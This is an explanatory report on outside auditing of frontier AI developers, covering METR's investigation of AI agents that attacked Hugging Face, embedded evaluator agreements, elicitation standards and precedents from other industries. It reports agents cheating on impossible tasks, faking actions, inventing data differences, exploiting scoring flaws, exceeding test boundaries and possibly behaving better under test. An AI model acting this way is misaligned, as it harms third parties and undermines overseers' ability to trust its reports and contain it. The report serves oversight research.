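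Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, making six days in all. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

The additional days changed what the investigators could see. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with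 nine OpenAI researchers. They did not learn until the third visit that a label they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent.

The three investigators could not read this much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have detected one. They also estimated that they had only a little over 90 per cent of the message board activity of the agents under investigation, and found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions those agents had faked, all on a small scale.

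OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with over a hundred in the private report. The investigators state at the top of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. Evaluators can depend on companies for future invitations even when they take no fee, and the investigators admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings.

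The investigation is hard to place on the assurance scale. Raw transcripts are better evidence than most AAL-1 work provides, but six days is shorter than even AAL-1 calls for, and the investigators examined one incident, which is a much narrower scope than a whole company. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did during those days, but it provides little basis for deciding whether OpenAI has dealt with the cause.

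METR has since described what it would need to find the cause of such an incident. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. For a more thorough study, they would remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

### Embedded evaluators

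An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, ideally with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei pledged in September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Anthropic's plan would let evaluators observe training, talk to staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

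The companies then had to agree on terms. Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for doing so, one of which gives it time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own rules.

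Publication was also an obstacle to agreement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November.

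| Evaluator and company | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with company hardware, office space and access similar to that of internal risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
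| Accenture's AI business, Faculty, at Anthropic | Model evaluations and simulated attacks | At an early stage | Weaker access and publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
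| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, documents and researchers | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest in the table. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the withheld information. METR's team was already in place when Anthropic made the announcement in October. SecureBio does not yet have comparable terms, but Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freer publication after its current review.

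OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, presents the programme as a pilot. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also counts the programme towards its commitments under the White House accord. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most revealing. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo that a safety check did not take place, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

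NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports researchers' fears that the programme is too weak. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, but notes that they have no access to the company's internal chat and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms. OpenAI can fairly reply that this is only a first phase, and it plans to give Transluce broader access for another eight weeks in early 2027.

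### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between the September pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had worked on or near its dealings with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack.

In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he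 had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three fired researchers warned in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni saying that some feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that the company forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it remained committed to embedding outside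 assessors. They gave no details of the breach, saying OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company that lets evaluators in needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and it may have good reasons for not publishing a personnel file. But employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably say less than they are permitted to. This would weaken an audit at AAL-2 or above, because the auditor relies on interviews to learn whether staff follow the written procedures. Clear written rules on what employees may share, agreed before an assessment starts, would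 protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

### Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour elsewhere

Even an evaluator with full access has to infer from a test how a model will behave in other circumstances. OpenAI points out that an agent's performance depends partly on its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and helps it recover from errors. The same model may fail a task in one harness and complete it in another. A useful report therefore has to state how the evaluator set up the test and which claim the test was designed to support.

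OpenAI (2026) explains that evaluators may deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability in cyberattacks, so the result does not show how the public version normally behaves. Such tests can also have effects outside the test. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the boundaries set for them.

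The Hugging Face attack shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task demands, and Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. An agent with a solvable task might never have joined in, so the test may have made the behaviour more common than it would be in normal use. But the agents still did harm by attacking a real company, and people outside the laboratory also give AI agents tasks that turn out to be impossible.

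Evaluators also worry about the opposite error. METR was concerned that Claude Opus 4.6 might behave better during a test if it could recognise it as one. Brundage and colleagues propose that AAL-2 auditors look for such effects by examining a model's internals, but they do not claim that this would catch every case. Evaluators also lack reliable methods for assessing large groups of agents. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation that he lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together.

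A correct finding can also stop being true when the developer updates the model or changes its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when an important one changes. Someone inside the company would usually be the first to know about such a change. This is one good reason to accept the Frontier Model Forum's view that outside assessment complements a developer's internal processes rather than replacing them. The developer can monitor its systems every day, while most outside evaluators still come for a few weeks. But internal monitoring needs outside checks too, as METR showed when a single staff member found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks.

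## How repeated audits could produce shared practice

An audit can set a precedent as well as produce a finding about one company. If a developer's framework calls for "thorough" testing, the auditor has to decide whether the testing was thorough. The developer may disagree, and whatever they settle on gives the word a more exact meaning. Auditors of other companies will eventually face the same question. If they can learn how others answered it, the answers might form a shared practice that no single developer wrote. Parts of this process have already happened in AI, but much of it is still conjecture.

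### The cycle from one audit to the next

Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The auditor finds that the developer gave the model ten attempts at each task, and objects that a real attacker could make thousands. The developer replies that extra attempts cost money and rarely change the result. The two agree to keep adding attempts until the success rate stops rising, and the auditor records the rule and the reasons for it.

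A second auditor then applies the rule at another company. A third would rather improve the harness than add attempts, so someone runs both methods on the same model to see which finds more. Evaluators use the results to write a common method, and the next year's audits show where it fails. At each step, someone has to share information that they may have a reason to keep private.

| Step | What the parties must share | Who might withhold it | Auditors contribute | Governments contribute | Developers contribute |
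|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply rough criteria | Test settings and logs | The developer, to protect secrets | A list of requirements they could not apply | Information about real threats | Access to models and staff |
| Dispute what counts as enough | Each side's reasons | The developer, or an auditor afraid of losing access | A view of what an attacker would try | Testers with classified knowledge | Knowledge of how the model works best |
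| Record the resolution | The decision and the facts behind it | The developer, through its contract | A case note with the secrets removed | A protected place to file it | Permission in the contract |
| Reuse it elsewhere | The case note | The first auditor, if its know-how wins it business | A report on whether the rule fitted | Use of the rule in their own tests | Acceptance of a rule settled at a rival |
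| Compare differing methods | Results of both methods on one model | A developer that admits only one auditor, or an auditor with a weak method | Full descriptions of their methods | Joint testing exercises | The same model version for everyone |
| Write down a common method | Drafts and objections | Anyone whose objection would reveal a secret | Wording drawn from cases | Meetings and a neutral host | Warnings about unworkable rules |
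| Test it in the next audits | Failures and doubtful passes | The developer, and the auditor that passed it | Repeat tests | Reports of incidents | Notice of changes that make the method obsolete |

The record needs to include reasons because a number alone is easy to misapply. A hundred attempts may be enough to test a model that fails at random, but they are useless if the model never gets past the first step because it lacks a tool.

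The first two steps happen in any serious audit, because the auditor cannot finish without them. The later steps mostly benefit other companies and auditors, so neither party to the original audit has much reason to pay for them. Governments or outside funders would probably have to cover much of the cost.

### How hard an evaluator must try

Capability elicitation means drawing out what a trained model can do. UK AISI lists several techniques, including prompts that encourage the model to plan, access to tools such as a command line, and generating many answers and choosing the best. Elicitation matters because a finding that a model lacks an ability is only as reliable as the effort made to elicit it. Elicitation is probably the evaluation practice that has gone furthest through the cycle.

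In its March 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) advised evaluators with several versions of a model or its harness to use the one that performs best and then sort the remaining failures. It called a failure "spurious" if someone could easily fix it and "real" if there was no obvious fix. In its example protocol, METR had evaluators tune their setup on one set of tasks and take the final score on another, so that they could not fit the setup to the test. METR also warned that an evaluator who wrongly treats a failure as spurious may overestimate the model.

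Limited time soon made the guidelines hard to apply. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, it kept finding failures that looked fixable, and it could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' capabilities while it had access to them. Developers also had trouble with elicitation, as Anthropic's 2024 self-review showed.

UK AISI took the practice further by publishing a checklist and standardising elicitation experiments across its own teams so that others could reproduce and compare them. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) published a report on how its member developers use outside assessors. The report did not set a standard, but it identified some obstacles to comparing results. An assessor who repeats a developer's test may find that small changes in the prompt alter the outcome, or that the original test contained an error. To repeat the test properly, the assessor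 needs a nearly identical model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and the Forum says this is often difficult to achieve.

A month later, the developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, tried to get these practices into an official standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, was drafting one on AI testing. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for an appendix on the most advanced general-purpose systems and pointed to its own reports as a source. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* had already put specific test methods in an appendix because they varied so much and some were immature. NIST's caution seems reasonable, since a standard that specified the elicitation methods of 2024 would have been out of date within a year.

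#### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) is the fullest statement by a developer so far. OpenAI argues that the right amount of effort depends on the claim. To estimate what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build. To rank two models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, even though a fixed harness may understate what one of the models can do. To test safeguards, they should match their effort to the resources of the attacker the safeguards are meant to stop.

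OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". In one example, UK AISI raised a model's budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score measures performance under a given budget, and that evaluators should report it as a lower bound on the model's ability. This partly solves the problem METR had with o1, because an evaluator that runs out of time can still report a useful result, as long as it does not present that result as an upper limit.

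Trying harder can also inflate a score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had sometimes earned credit by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those runs. OpenAI therefore wants standards to require evaluators to report what they claimed, which system they tested and on which tasks, how they drew out the result, how much they spent, and how they checked for such shortcuts.

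OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent, and gives them guidance on getting the best performance from a model. This is a sensible minimum, since ordinary users have Codex too, but an evaluator who stopped there would be relying on the developer's method. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object more generally that companies that build and sell AI help design evaluations that people then treat as standards, although standards imply a process of deliberation and consensus. They also point out that evaluations serve as marketing. Strong elicitation makes OpenAI's models look more dangerous, so encouraging it would otherwise count in the company's favour, but it also makes the models look more capable.

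#### The first guidance from governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, including UK AISI and CAISI. In July 2026, it completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance advises evaluators to divide their test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for trying things out by hand and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning prompts and settings and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score only. It also advises them to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why.

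NAAIMES credits the three-way split to UK AISI's elicitation protocol and refers readers to METR's example protocol for tests of agents, which is direct evidence that evaluators' methods are spreading. It is harder to say where the idea began, because machine-learning researchers had separated tuning data from test data long before METR did. NAAIMES and OpenAI also agree that how far to standardise the setup depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

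The guidance does not specify how much effort is enough or whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. It also lacks detailed advice on AI agents, where the choice of harness and budget can matter most. The members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For now, governments have a common method for simpler tests, but OpenAI has published more detailed advice on agents than the network has.

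Strong elicitation has made it harder to contain models during tests. In August, OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models went beyond the boundaries of outside tests. These incidents involved both the test setups and the models' growing abilities. A rule that evaluators should lower safeguards and give a model every useful tool now needs a matching rule on containment.

### What evaluators have agreed among themselves

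Evaluators have also begun to write rules for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI, has produced a standard called AEF-1. It mostly covers the conditions an evaluator needs. These affect elicitation because an evaluator cannot try hard to draw out a model's capabilities without the right access.

SecureBio, a member that helped develop AEF-1, has explained how it meets the standard. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training so it can measure the model's underlying ability. It discloses which versions it received and says publicly if its access was too limited to judge something relevant. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on the results and chooses its own methods. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential information for redaction, but they cannot use redactions to hide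 poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

These terms also address a weakness of system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. System cards often summarise outside tests, but a summary that omits the budget or the version tested is of little use to another evaluator. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

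SecureBio has added practices that AEF-1 does not include. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's score on those with its score on the others, which can reveal whether a developer has trained on the test. It also gives developers only summary scores, so they cannot tell which tasks to improve on. If other evaluators adopt these practices and a later edition of AEF-1 includes them, that would be a good example of the cycle.

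Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*, though staff at AVERI, the non-profit he co-founded to promote frontier AI auditing, helped write the standard. He wants a more detailed "gold standard" that settles questions such as when auditors should see information about training and whether they should work on company laptops.

### How much of the cycle has happened

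METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports document the early steps well. For elicitation, evaluators have also reused each other's methods and written down a common method.

However, the common method came mostly from research teams and meetings, not from a record of audit disputes. CAISI hosted members of the government network and industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) says that the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's existing work, including a draft guide. The network completed its guidance around the time of a second meeting in Seoul. Participants surely drew on their experience testing models, but the public record does not show that any particular disagreement between an auditor and a developer led to a specific rule.

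Little evidence supports the other steps. The best-known elicitation results come from different evaluators using different tasks, so they do not show which method works better on the same model. The network's guidance was about five months old in early December 2026, and no published study appears to have tested whether evaluators who follow it get more consistent or accurate results.

Elicitation is also an unusually favourable case because an evaluator can double the budget and both sides can measure whether the score rises. It is much harder to measure whether a safety officer has enough authority to stop a release, or whether staff feel free to report problems. Repeated audits may produce shared practice on those questions too, but the history of elicitation is weak evidence that they will.

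### Testing whether auditors agree

Before anyone writes a criterion into a specification, it would help to know whether two competent auditors would apply it in the same way. They can find out by judging the same evidence separately and comparing their answers. The share of answers that match is misleading on its own, because two auditors who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention to the evidence. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

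kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the auditors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a control. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

In an invented example, two auditors judge 40 controls, first under the original wording of a criterion and then under a tighter one.

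| | Original wording | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the control | 24 | 27 |
| Both fail it | 6 | 9 |
| Only the first auditor passes it | 6 | 2 |
| Only the second auditor passes it | 4 | 2 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance, p_e | 0.60 | about 0.60 |
| Kappa | 0.375 | about 0.75 |

Under the original wording, the first auditor passes 30 of the 40 controls and the second passes 28. By chance, both would pass a control 52.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.70) and both would fail it 7.5 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.30), so p_e is 0.60. The auditors actually agree on 75 per cent of the controls, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.375. They achieve a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance, compared with about three quarters under the tighter wording.

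Forty controls are too few to estimate kappa precisely. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.71 under the original wording and from 0.52 to 0.98 under the tighter one. The intervals overlap, so the improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when almost every control passes. If both auditors passed 36 controls and each failed two that the other passed, they would agree on 90 per cent of the controls, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. A useful trial therefore needs a fair number of controls that ought to fail, which the organisers may have to create themselves if the companies are well prepared.

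The auditors should also test the tighter wording on new controls. If they rewrite a criterion after arguing over 40 cases and then judge the same 40 again, they may agree only because they remember what they decided. Evaluators keep their tuning questions separate from their final test for the same reason. NAAIMES suggests measuring agreement between the AI judges that score a model's answers. Measuring agreement between human auditors would be a small extension, though no published frontier AI audit appears to have done so.

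Auditors can agree closely on whether a developer met a criterion even when the criterion is a poor one. For example, two auditors would agree almost perfectly on whether a developer gave its model ten attempts at each task, even if a real attacker would make a thousand. Testing the criterion itself requires comparing audit results with what happens later. For elicitation, this could mean checking whether users or other researchers soon get a model to do things that an evaluator had reported it could not do. Brundage and colleagues similarly want the auditing system to update its standards based on real-world outcomes. Rewording a criterion can fix low kappa, but if auditors agree on it and still keep missing dangerous abilities, its content has to change.

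### What stops methods from converging

There are still very few audits to learn from. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports can show how METR thinks, but not whether other auditors would agree. Models also change between reviews, so a disagreement over one model may never come up again in the same form.

Contracts keep many of the lessons from audits private. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information under custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Other auditors could have learned a lot from the full report that METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI on its monitoring, but attackers could have learned from it too.

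Some of this conflict is avoidable, because a method is often less sensitive than the evidence that led to it. An auditor could publish the rule "keep raising the budget until the score levels off" without saying which attack worked. Canada's AI safety institute takes a similar position in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asking evaluators to state explicitly what they are testing for and in which context of use. According to UK AISI's summary, the institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold dangerous datasets and jailbreak details.

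Other evaluators share the Hugging Face investigators' worry about future invitations. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, who says evaluators have told her "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". If auditors leave out their sharpest disagreements for this reason, other auditors won't see the cases that would teach them most.

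Comparing methods requires at least two auditors to examine the same thing, which rarely happens. OpenAI, for example, gave each of its four embedded evaluators a different task. This lets them examine more, and with so few qualified evaluators it may be the best use of their time. But if Apollo, one of the four, misses something, the other three will probably not notice. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Assigning even one task to two groups would give the field some of its first direct evidence on whether their methods produce the same results.

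Reports also differ in scope, and readers often cannot tell by how much. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as the auditor's background, conflicts of interest and level of access. The paper proposes a short standard form for this information. A common form would make reports easier to compare, but according to UK AISI, the evaluators who met in San Diego had not settled how flexible a template should be. METR set a good example when it expanded its set of tasks and moved to different testing software. It reported the change and retested models under the new setup, so that readers would not mistake a change in the measurement for a change in the models.

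Even if auditors converge, they may settle on whichever checks are easiest to pass. NAAIMES warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score and away from those they care about. Organisations assessed only to satisfy a law are also more likely to do the minimum, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio. For elicitation, the minimum would be to run each model once through a standard harness such as Codex and report the score. Developers would save time, auditors could take on more clients, and any two auditors would agree on whether the company had done it.

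## How four other industries replaced company-written rules

If frontier AI companies lose sole control of their safety rules, they will follow boiler makers, shops that take payment cards, American accountants and American nuclear operators, who have all gone through some version of this change. A different kind of body took over the rules in each case. Because all four industries ended up with common rules, they show how such a change can happen but not how often it fails.

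### Steam boilers

In the nineteenth century, the people who built or ran American boilers largely decided how strong to make them and how hard to run them. No state had a legal code for boilers, according to *140 Years and Counting*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). By 1890 the country had about 100,000 boilers, typically running at 80 pounds per square inch, up from 30 in 1850. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* explains that many users turned up the pressure to get more work out of the machine. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in ASME's first decade.

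Boiler inspection came before common rules. After a boiler at a German brewery exploded in 1865 and killed one person, more than twenty business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces Germany's TÜV inspection organisations back to this association. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began offering both inspection and insurance in 1866. An insurer has a good reason to inspect carefully, because it pays for the damage if a boiler it insures explodes.

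On 10 March 1905 an old boiler, in use while a newer one was under maintenance, exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion levelled the factory, killed 58 people and injured 117, according to ASME. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules into law in 1907. If every state had written its own, manufacturers could have faced dozens of different codes. In 1911 ASME formed a committee to draft standard specifications for building boilers and caring for them in service, as the Oak Ridge National Laboratory Review article *Pressure vessel safety* recounts. ASME published the first code, a 114-page book, in 1915.

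ASME could not fine anyone or close a factory. The code became legally binding only where a state or city adopted it, which took longer still, though insurers and buyers could also require it in contracts. *Pressure vessel safety* credits codes and standards with making catastrophic failures rare. That is plausible, but steel and manufacturing methods improved over the same decades. States adopted the code at different times, so comparing their explosion records would be better evidence than the general decline.

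The main difference from AI is that the physics of a boiler stays the same. A simple cylindrical shell bursts at a pressure of roughly

p = 2st / D

where s is the strength of the metal, t is the thickness of the wall and D is the diameter. The authors of a code can calculate this pressure, require a safety margin below it and expect the rule to hold for as long as people build boilers that way. No formula relates a model's size or training to how much it could help someone make a weapon, and a new harness can change the answer without any change to the model. Even with stable physics, the boiler code has grown to 28 books.

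### Payment cards

The companies that had to follow the rules for card security never wrote them. According to the payment processor Worldpay, Visa announced a security programme in 1999 for businesses that handled its customers' data and put it into force in 2001. The other large American card brands soon started their own, so a shop that took several kinds of card had to satisfy several programmes. O'Reilly's *PCI DSS*, a practical guide to the rules, describes this as a heavy burden on merchants and their payment processors.

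Visa and Mastercard agreed on a common text, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), in 2004. On 7 September 2006 they joined American Express, Discover and the Japanese brand JCB in founding a council to own and maintain it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) announced version 1.1 of the standard the same day. The council took ownership five years after the first programme came into force.

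According to Visa's *Security Standards*, the standard has twelve basic requirements, including maintaining a firewall and replacing the passwords that suppliers set on new equipment. An assessor can check most of these directly. The council trains and certifies assessors, and all five brands recognise its approval, so a merchant no longer needs a different assessor for each brand. The council leaves enforcement to the brands, each of which runs its own compliance programme and makes the standard binding through the contracts that let merchants take its cards.

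The council called itself independent, and it is independent of any single brand. The five founders share ownership and governance equally, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *About Us*. Merchants, banks and processors can comment on drafts and elect or join a board of advisers, but they do not control the text. PCI DSS is therefore a third-party specification from a merchant's point of view, but its owners are hardly neutral because they have an interest in making merchants pay for security that protects the brands.

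Merchants clearly gained a single text and a single list of assessors, but it is much less clear how far the standard reduced theft. The 2006 announcement promised better protection for more than a billion card users but gave no figures. Counting breaches would not settle the question either, because online shopping was growing and criminals were changing their methods.

Card brands also have leverage that is missing in frontier AI. A shop that can no longer take Visa loses sales the same day. Cloud companies could in principle cut off an AI developer's computing power, but the largest have invested in frontier developers or are developers themselves. A business customer can refuse to buy a model, but the developer can usually sell it to someone else.

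### Accounting and auditing

American accountants gave up control of two sets of rules, almost thirty years apart. Accounting standards determine how a company reports its finances, and auditing standards determine how an outsider checks the report. In frontier AI, accounting standards would correspond to a specification for developers, and auditing standards to rules for auditors, such as AEF-1.

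Until 1973 the Accounting Principles Board, a part-time committee of the accountants' professional body, wrote US accounting standards. Critics thought its members were too close to their firms and clients. That year the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) replaced it, with full-time members who had to give up their previous jobs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees US stock markets, has the legal power to set accounting rules for listed companies. It recognised the FASB's standards as authoritative, which made a private body's standards binding but left the government able to overrule them.

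Auditors kept control of their own standards for much longer, and reviewed one another's work. In a report to Congress, the SEC (1980) described the private sector's efforts to establish "meaningful" self-regulation and self-discipline, keep accountants independent and improve standard-setting. It had covered the same subject in 1978 and 1979. The profession had more than two decades to make its own system work while the SEC monitored it.

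Congress ended that arrangement in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, which had also paid its auditor millions in consulting fees. The new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The SEC must approve its standards. The PCAOB began by adopting the profession's existing auditing standards on an interim basis, so the standards changed little at first, even though a new body controlled them. The card brands similarly gave their council a standard that Visa and Mastercard had already agreed on. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the PCAOB for AI, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

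It is hard to tell how much the PCAOB improved audits, because a bad audit can stay hidden until the company fails or corrects its accounts. The 2002 law that created the PCAOB also made executives certify their companies' accounts and stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, so any improvement could have several causes. Inspection results can show whether audit firms follow the standards, but that doesn't establish that the standards make audits better.

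Accountants also had a common unit, money, and centuries-old methods of bookkeeping, though they may disagree about when to record a sale. An auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much cash a company holds. Evaluators of AI models have no common unit for how dangerous a model is, and no outside institution holds a record of the model's abilities that they could check the developer's claims against.

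### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, already set legal requirements for reactors, but each utility largely decided how to train its staff and run its plants. William Lee, a utility executive, later told the NRC that the industry had equated safety with compliance and had learned that this was wrong (NRC, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the industry also had to set and enforce its own standards.

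The industry moved quickly. Its representatives met NRC staff on 17 August to discuss a new institute (Mattson, 1979), and Loftness (1979) sent the NRC's chairman a draft plan on 5 September. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December, nine months after the accident. By March 1980 it had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities, and a first-year budget of $11 million. It also had two inspection teams, which called their first visits "pilot" evaluations because they were still working out their criteria and methods.

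INPO's president, Pate, reports in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* that it had carried out 231 evaluations by June 1986, at intervals of about 15 months. The evaluations cover management, training, maintenance and equipment condition. Experienced people from other utilities take part and see how another plant works. INPO now also monitors plant data continuously between visits. A utility can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

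#### How INPO puts pressure on its members

INPO cannot legally shut down a plant, so it works mainly through chief executives. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes one who used the phrase "management by embarrassment" to describe how INPO's president showed every utility's grade by name at an annual meeting, from the ones down to the fives.

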